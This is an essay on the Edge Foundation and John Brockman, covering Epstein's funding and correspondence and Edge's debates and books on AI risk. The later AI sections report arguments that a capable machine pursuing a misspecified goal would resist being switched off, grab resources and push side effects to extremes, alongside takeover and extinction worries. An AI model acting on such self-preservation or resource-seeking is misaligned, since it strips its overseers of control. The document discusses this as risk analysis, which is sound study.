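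Edge also held master classes, which it filmed and put online, though only invited guests could ask questions. In July 2007 Daniel Kahneman taught a two-day class in Napa, California, on how people think and make decisions. His twenty or so students included Jeff Bezos, Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, and Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia. Kahneman returned in 2008 with the economists Richard Thaler and Sendhil Mullainathan, and Elon Musk was among those who came. In 2009 the geneticists George Church and Craig Venter taught synthetic genomics in West Hollywood, and the class visited Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The last class, in July 2015, was on forecasting, and Edge published eight and a half hours of recordings and 61,000 words of transcript from it. In that class the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that 284 experts had made 28,000 predictions for his research and had done only slightly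 better than chance.

The dinners began in 1984 with a dinner for software entrepreneurs at a trade fair in Atlanta, which reporters named the "Millionaires' Dinner". By 1999 Brockman was holding a dinner each year alongside the TED conference in California and had changed "millionaires" to "billionaires". The Wall Street Journal noted in 2000 that few of the guests at that year's dinner in Monterey had a billion dollars, and that most of them took the name as a joke at their expense. In 2003 he tried calling it "The Science Dinner", but he reported a year later that everyone had yawned, so it was "back to the money-sex-power thing". He was probably being flippant, though his guests do seem to have preferred the billionaire theme. Morozov quoted the remark in a Guardian article and asked whether this was the new mode of intellectual discourse that the third culture had promised (excerpted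 in Ravitch's 2019 blog post, *Evgeny Morozov on the Moral Bankruptcy of Techno Elites*).

### Who paid

The financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor and served 13 months in jail. Police arrested him again in July 2019 on federal sex-trafficking charges, and he killed himself in custody that August. Reporters then began to ask how he had come to know so many scientists.

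In September 2019 Peter Aldhous of BuzzFeed News reviewed the Edge Foundation's tax filings for 2001 to 2017. Foundations associated with Epstein had given $638,000 of the almost $857,000 it received in donations, or about three-quarters. Morozov had already published the same $638,000 total for 2001 to 2015, and said Epstein was the only donor in many of those years. The totals match because Epstein's last recorded gift was in 2015.

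There are no recorded gifts from Epstein between 2006 and 2008, while the police and the courts were dealing with his first case. He then gave at least $50,000 a year in 2009, 2010 and 2011, and $30,000 in 2015. At least $180,000, more than a quarter of his total, came after his conviction for sex offences.

BuzzFeed News concluded that Edge could not have held its full range of events without Epstein. The figures support this, but Edge did not need his money to keep its website going. Income from books covered the running costs of about $1.27 million and left roughly $210,000. With that and about $219,000 from other donors, Edge could have paid for about three-fifths of the $706,000 it spent on travel, conferences and meetings. Epstein also funded the foundation's only major grant in those years, a $100,000 prize for the quantum-computing pioneer David Deutsch. Deutsch told BuzzFeed News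 that he thought Edge had mentioned the sponsor's name, but that it had meant nothing to him.

In return, Epstein met people. Photographs showed him at the 1999 and 2000 dinners, and in 2002 he flew Brockman, Pinker, Dawkins and Daniel Dennett to TED on his jet. Pinker says in Scientific American's *Why did Jeffrey Epstein cultivate famous scientists?* that he went at Brockman's request and immediately thought Epstein was "a dilettante and a smartass". In 2011, after his release, Epstein attended the billionaires' dinner, where Bezos, Brin and Musk were also guests, and that summer's master class. Nobody has reported wrongdoing at the events. By September 2019, someone had removed Epstein's profile and several photographs from the Edge site, and his name from the caption to the picture taken on the plane.

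### The emails

Brockman also recommended Epstein privately. In September 2013 he told Morozov by email that Epstein, who would soon be in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had asked whom to meet there, and that he had suggested Morozov. He called Epstein "extremely bright and interesting" and generous to "many of our friends and clients". He mentioned that Epstein had got into trouble and spent a year in jail. He also described finding Epstein and Prince Andrew having their feet massaged by two young Russian women at Epstein's house in New York. When Morozov showed no interest in meeting billionaires, Brockman answered that one who owned Victoria's Secret and a modelling agency was "a different kind of animal". (Epstein did not own Victoria's Secret. He had managed the money of the man whose company did.)

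Morozov published the exchange in August 2019. He argued that Brockman had acted as Epstein's public-relations man and could not believe that Brockman knew nothing of Epstein's sexual behaviour. The emails prove that Brockman knew about the jail sentence and did not see it as a reason to avoid an introduction, but they do not prove that he knew of any continuing abuse.

Morozov called on Brockman to close the foundation, repent in public and retire, and said he would leave the agency unless Brockman explained himself. A month later, BuzzFeed News described Morozov as a former client. The writer Naomi Wolf had already left at the end of July, and the science journalist Carl Zimmer had asked Edge to delete his profile and contributions. Most contributors did nothing. Brockman did not respond to Morozov, BuzzFeed News or, in 2026, Scientific American, and none of them found any public statement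 by him on the subject.

On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released more than three million further pages from its investigations of Epstein. A name in these files is not evidence of a crime. Many of the references to magazines, for instance, are only advertising or forwarded articles, according to Scientific American's *Epstein files show a complicated relationship with science and journalism*. Rushkoff and Heffernan are in the files because Brockman had included Epstein in his group emails. Air Mail's *Edge Lord* quotes another message, in which Nicholas Christakis, a Yale professor who had spoken at an Edge seminar in 2013, tells Epstein that he had not known of the link with Brockman but "should have guessed".

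In 2018 Brockman was planning a retreat at a luxury farm in Connecticut, and his guest list included two women. Epstein told him not to bother with diversity, since the old conferences had not. "The women are all weak, and a distraction sorry," he wrote. Kutz, who reported the exchange for The 19th, a news organisation that covers gender and politics, says that Brockman defended including the women. He said that they had taken part in a related book on AI, and that no publisher would now buy such a book with essays by 25 men and no women. He also complained that #MeToo had become "a McCarthy-ism moment on steroids", and wondered whether it might look better if Epstein stayed away.

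Kutz does not name the meeting, but it was almost certainly the Possible Minds Conference, held at Winvian Farm in Morris, Connecticut, on 8 and 9 September 2018. The place and year match, and the related book, *Possible Minds*, is subtitled *25 Ways of Looking at AI*. If so, Brockman kept the women on the list. The fifteen speakers in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* include two women, the art historian Caroline Jones and the psychologist Alison Gopnik. Epstein is not among the sixteen people named in the group photograph, but that does not prove he stayed away.

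The science writer Philip Ball, in *Epstein and the moral rot of US public intellectuals*, gives Brockman some credit, saying the files show him "pushing back" on Epstein's suggestion that women lack the intellect to contribute. Brockman did overrule his largest donor, at a time when the foundation had hardly any others. That was the right thing to do, but in the reply that Kutz reports, his reasons are commercial. He argues that publishers insist on including women and that the climate has changed, and he never tells Epstein that he is wrong about them. Ball may have had other messages in mind.

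### Who was invited, and whether Edge still publishes

Four-fifths of the contributors listed on Edge in 2019 were men. Heffernan, a former client and member, writes that Edge actively excluded its few women from conferences and dinners. The site's own programmes support her for some years but not for others. No women spoke at the farm in 2001, 2002 or 2007. One of the eight speakers at a 2010 conference on morality was a woman, as were two of the ten at a social-science seminar in 2013 and five of the nine at the next such seminar, in 2014. The 2018 figure, two out of fifteen, is harder to excuse because Brockman could evidently find women when he looked for them.

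Rushkoff complains about the dinners, recalling one in New York, in about 1999 or 2000, at which the host berated him for wasting his extra place on a lesbian. His guest was the founder of an online literary magazine. The host told him that a young writer was supposed to "raise the quotient in the room", and Rushkoff understood from the tables of middle-aged men and young women that this meant bringing someone decorative. He does not name the host, but identifies him as the agent who sent out the yearly questions. The account rests on one man's memory after a quarter of a century, and elsewhere in the essay he dates the dinner to the mid-1990s. He also says that Epstein paid for it, but the tax filings that reporters examined cannot confirm this because they start in 2001.

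Both writers also see a connection between Epstein's money and the ideas on Edge. Rushkoff argues that scientists who described people as vehicles for their genes gave Epstein an excuse for treating them as objects. Heffernan calls the whole enterprise a eugenics project. She cites Pinker, who in 2006 asked Edge's readers, among other things, whether men have an innate tendency to rape. But Edge's yearly question was about dangerous ideas that year, and Pinker raised the issue without answering it. Her charge also covers more than 900 people, including novelists, artists and Morozov, who did not share one philosophy. Ball's criticism is more moderate and more persuasive. He thinks Brockman's effort to put science at the centre of culture was commendable and that many of his contributors had no link to Epstein. He objects to the determination to win the argument and the contempt for other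 ways of seeing the world that he found in much of the discussion on Edge. Dawkins's email to Dyson would be a mild example.

The last billionaires' dinner took place in March 2015, the year of Epstein's final recorded gift. The foundation received $5,477 in 2016 and 2017 combined, all from one donor. The website was still posting regular videos in September 2019, and it later released the complete Possible Minds talks, more than ten hours in total, for a Thanksgiving weekend. By February 2026, Heffernan was calling it dormant.

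## The debates and books on artificial intelligence

Brockman had known leading AI researchers for about thirty years before he began to organise public debates on the dangers of their work. In the early 1980s the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to produce intelligent software, alarmed American researchers. Heinz Pagels arranged a small private meeting with the project's leaders to find out how serious the threat was. According to Edge, the group consisted of Brockman, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy of Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum, Roger Schank of Yale, Joseph Traub of Columbia and Pamela McCorduck. Brockman was also the agent for Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book about the project. The project later fizzled out.

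In July 2001 Brockman invited seven scientists to his Connecticut farm to talk about computation. They could not agree on what it is or when it is a useful way to describe nature. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that people in other fields overused computing as a metaphor. Another guest, Jordan Pollack, said that "Moore's Law won't solve AI", meaning that faster chips would not help until researchers knew how to organise systems as complex as living ones. This claim looks weaker now, because much of the later progress came from training neural networks with far more computing power. A second group, which included Minsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, met in 2002 and tried to define the universe. Minsky said it was silly to say that the universe exists, because that makes it one of the things in the universe.

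### "The Myth of AI"

In November 2014 Lanier visited Brockman in San Francisco, bothered by news reports that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking thought AI could threaten human existence. Lanier talked for an hour without interruption, and within a week Brockman had published the result as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014).

Lanier objected to the belief that AI techniques are leading to a new and superior kind of being, not to the techniques themselves, some of which he had worked on. He compared this belief to a religion and thought it did more harm than the machines. The belief encourages researchers to promise too much, and when they fail to deliver, funding collapses and careers end. It also makes people too willing to accept what a program recommends. A company that suggests books or partners learns from its customers' choices, but if most of those customers have been following its suggestions,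 it can't find out what they would have chosen by themselves, only which manipulations work.

Lanier's most serious complaint was that translation programs use translators' work without paying them. The programs match new text against an enormous stock of translations made by people, and they need new examples every day because slang and the news keep changing. The company then presents the result as the achievement of a machine. Lanier compared this to workers building a pyramid supposedly for a god but really for the priests.

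Lanier addressed the fear of extinction by imagining cheap drones that hunt and kill people, sent out by terrorists or bored teenagers in one case and by an AI in the other. He argued that people die either way, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. He added that no algorithm was yet good enough to run such an attack.

Lanier is persuasive about drones, but he assumes that the dangerous equipment is separate from the AI and that people can keep it separate. He also doesn't account for an intelligent attacker's ability to anticipate what the defenders will do. Gizmodo nevertheless took Lanier's side in its headline, *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself*.

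Eighteen people replied on Edge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that the machines people feared might be centuries away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), which studies the risks of advanced AI, complained that several participants had misunderstood the case for concern. Brockman's introduction had mentioned *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but some of the replies criticised arguments that Bostrom does not make. MIRI thought that getting rid of people could be a useful step towards almost any goal a machine might have, and did not expect machines to hate people.

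The best reply was a late one, "Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story against Brooks, to show that a discovery can come within hours of an expert calling it impossible. One well-chosen case does not make a fast breakthrough likely, and Russell himself said that it proved nothing about AI. He wanted only to show that a confident prediction of "not for centuries" is weak evidence.

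His main argument is about what he called "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not about machines becoming conscious or evil. A designer gives the machine a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the machine chooses the actions with the best expected score. The score may leave out things people care about, because human values are very hard to write down. A capable machine will also try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because it needs both to finish its task.

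Russell then explained why a small omission can do great damage. If a machine's score depends on only some of the variables that affect an outcome, the machine will often push the others to extreme values when that improves the score even slightly. A machine told only to maximise a farm's harvest, for example, has no reason to leave any water in the river. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

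He also had an answer to the point about drones, though he did not mention them. A machine connected to the internet can already reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, so there is no single dangerous device to lock away. He proposed changing the aim of AI research from intelligence alone to intelligence provably aligned with human values, which would make alignment a normal part of the field, as containment is in nuclear fusion research. This is difficult because people's values conflict and somebody has to decide whose count. He did not discuss Lanier's unpaid translators, whose grievance is equally strong whether or not AI is dangerous.

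The research group AI Impacts later used the comment as the basis for a short reference page, *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*.

### Machines that think

Two months later, Brockman's yearly question was "What do you think about machines that think?" Nearly 200 people answered, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, and their essays were published later in 2015 as a book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*. The prompt began with the old philosophical question of whether computers can "really" think, then quickly turned to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It cited warnings from Bostrom, Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees. Contributors who thought the danger was exaggerated therefore had to begin by disagreeing with the question.

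Steven Pinker argued that stories of AI taking over project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence, which is only the ability to achieve goals and doesn't make a machine want power. Rodney Brooks, in "Mistaking Performance for Competence", warned that when people see a program do one thing well, they assume it has the general understanding a person would need to do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote about what he called the value-loading problem, which is how to make a very powerful machine want what people want. He thought this mattered more than anything else about AI because so much depends on it. Bostrom's answer was shorter and more cautious. He wrote that machines were still bad at thinking outside a few narrow areas and that nobody knew when they would overtake people, but that the result could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen. He also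 thought most people formed opinions about it too quickly.

Pinker and Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, but they differed over whether it brings good sense. Pinker has argued that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. Russell answered this point on Edge with the familiar example of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It might invent incredible technologies to turn all the matter within reach into paper clips, and Russell agreed that its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". But AI researchers had always treated the goal as supplied from outside, and the machine has no reason to question it. A machine can understand that nobody wanted so many paper clips and still go on making them. Pinker's argument holds only if the machine also cares what its makers meant, and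 researchers would have to build in that concern.

### "Possible Minds"

Brockman's next project took longer. It began in September 2016, when he met a group of researchers and writers at the Mayflower Grace Hotel in Washington, Connecticut, and continued with more meetings and dinners. Edge thanks 52 people for taking part, including Bostrom, the film director Terry Gilliam, the singer Chrissie Hynde and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019) collected 25 essays from the project, none of them by Hassabis or anyone else from a leading AI company. The publisher said that the contributors had been thinking about AI for most of their careers, but this seems unlikely to be true of the geneticist George Church or the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist.

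The common starting point was Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his 1950 book for general readers, published two years after *Cybernetics*. Wiener feared that people would hand their decisions to machines, or to organisations that treat people as machine parts, and ended by warning that "the choice of good and evil knocks at our door". Brockman chose the book partly for personal reasons, since his interest in the subject began when John Cage gave him *Cybernetics*. He explained his choice in *Deep Thinking*, an early version of his own book, which a US congressional committee released in 2025 among its Epstein documents. At the first meeting, he wrote, it became clear that the excitement and fear about AI resembled the way Wiener's ideas had spread in the 1960s.

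The physicist Seth Lloyd thought that Wiener went wrong exactly where he extended cybernetics to human beings, and the historian David Kaiser found many of Wiener's arguments closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first. Russell, who drew on Wiener the most, took his title, "The Purpose Put Into the Machine", from a 1960 article in which Wiener said that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. Russell suggested building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from how they behave. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has made a mistake.

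Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, was the most alarmed. He wrote that continued progress could start "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". The physicist Max Tegmark, who thought AI could bring great benefits, wanted researchers to work out in advance what might go wrong.

On the other side, Pinker repeated that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless megalomaniacs". That is true, but Russell's machine seeks resources only to finish its job, which requires no lust for power. Daniel Dennett took a more practical position, writing that people need "intelligent tools" and do not need artificial conscious agents. Following this advice would avoid some hard moral questions about machines that can suffer. It would do less to solve Russell's problem, because a machine without consciousness can still pursue the wrong goal.

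The publisher listed Brooks with Pinker and Dennett as someone with "a very different view" from the worriers. Yet Brooks wrote that the present situation was perhaps "much more pernicious than even [Wiener's] worst imagined fears". He worried about the damage that existing technology was already doing, such as insecure software and companies that track their users. The inventor Daniel Hillis did not fit the division either. He described corporations and nation states as superintelligences made of people and machines, with goals of their own that may not suit the people who created them.

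### Launch and reviews

Brockman promoted the book with more debates. Thirteen people spoke at a sold-out 90-minute event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 21 February 2019, according to Harvard Book Store. Four days later, in San Francisco, he interviewed Brooks, Russell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik for the Long Now Foundation. In March more than 1,200 people heard Dennett and the philosopher David Chalmers discuss whether superintelligence is impossible, according to Edge's *Special Events*. Pioneer Works, the host, promised in its notice, *On Possible Minds*, that the evening would "demur to be contentious".

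The reviews that Brockman quotes are all favourable. Kirkus recommended the book as an introduction, and Foreign Affairs praised its humility about the limits of the human mind. Publishers Weekly overstated the contributors' agreement when it said that they disagree on the answers but agree on the main question, which is what dangers AI might present to humankind. Church was more concerned about the rights of machines, Kaiser wrote about the history of the word "information", and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram looked forward to human immortality.

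### Kahneman's complaint

Some of the same people had already met again at Winvian Farm in September 2018. Edge describes this conference as following on from the book's publication, but its own list of events dates it five months earlier. Brockman's archive also names Russell, Tallinn, Tegmark, Brooks, Dennett and Pinker as the opposing voices there. Only Brooks was among the fifteen speakers, so nobody from the most worried group spoke. Epstein, Edge's main donor, was probably absent too, because Brockman emailed him on the last day about what the guests had been saying (*the meeting*, 2018).

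Brooks asked whether the comparison of brains with computers had become a dead end, much as Lanier had at the farm in 2001. The psychologist Tom Griffiths described a difficulty for Russell's plan. A superintelligent machine that learns what people want by watching them has to allow for their limitations. Otherwise it might conclude from their failure to cure cancer that they do not care about curing it.

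Daniel Kahneman, who did not attend, made the most useful criticism. He was puzzled by how often people said what AI "is" and what it "cannot do", when the new AI was less than ten years old and changing so quickly that such statements were "dated almost before they are uttered". He thought them trivial as descriptions of the present, and nobody had defended them as claims about the next thirty years. He recalled a teacher who said in the 1950s that computers would "never" understand language, and then explained that by "never" he meant at least fifty years. He also reminded the sceptics that two brilliant people, one of whom was Minsky, had helped to bring on a collapse in AI research by proving the limits of a single-layer perceptron, an early neural network. Networks with more layers later overcame those limits.

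Two of Gopnik's claims in *Possible Minds* show how far he was right. She wrote that even the most advanced AI was far from solving problems that four-year-olds solve with ease. That is no longer true in general, because chatbots now talk fluently and answer everyday questions that the programs of 2019 could not. She also thought that programmers could take hints from the way children learn, and this still holds, because a four-year-old picks up language from a tiny fraction of the words that a chatbot needs.

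A claim by the computer scientist Judea Pearl has lasted better. He wrote that deep learning usually gives the right result, but when it fails "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". Researchers can now identify what many individual parts of a network do. But when a model writes out its reasoning, the account doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so a reader can't rely on it to find the mistake. Pearl was describing how people build these systems, which has changed less than what the systems can do.

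### Brockman's own view

Brockman opens his introduction to *Possible Minds* by calling AI "the Second Coming and the Apocalypse at the same time". The phrase helps sell a book of opposing essays but doesn't commit him to either side. He notes that the founders of the dominant technology companies have fortunes of $65 billion, $90 billion and $130 billion, and that warnings from Musk, Bostrom and others have led to well-funded AI safety institutes. He asks whether humanity will be able to control a machine that improves itself, and leaves the answer to his contributors. His firmest opinion is that people have absorbed cybernetics so completely that it no longer needs a name.

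He had sounded less concerned in 2014. When Georg Diez of Der Spiegel asked what would happen once machines became superior to people and no longer needed them, Brockman replied, "These are very German questions." The interview appeared three days after Lanier's essay. The replies to Lanier may have changed his mind, or he may have seen how much interest the subject attracted. In his early books he had dismissed the idea that human beings are the final goal of evolution, so he was never likely to be among those most worried about AI.

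### Clients who write about AI

Brockman's agency has represented writers with very different opinions of AI. In 2001 the New York Times reporter Dennis Overbye described him as the agent of the scientists at his farm, who included the computer scientists Lanier, Pollack and David Gelernter. The newspaper had earlier identified Pinker and Dennett as clients.

At least two of the 25 contributors to *Possible Minds*, Pinker and Dennett, were Brockman's clients. There were probably more, since 23 of the 25 had already published books and the agency specialised in popular science. Pinker and Dennett both doubted the more frightening predictions, but this is weak evidence that Brockman favoured the doubters, because he gave Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark the same platform. Representing contributors did give him a financial interest in public attention to the debate, whichever side prevailed, since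 his clients had included both advocates and critics of AI from the early 1980s.
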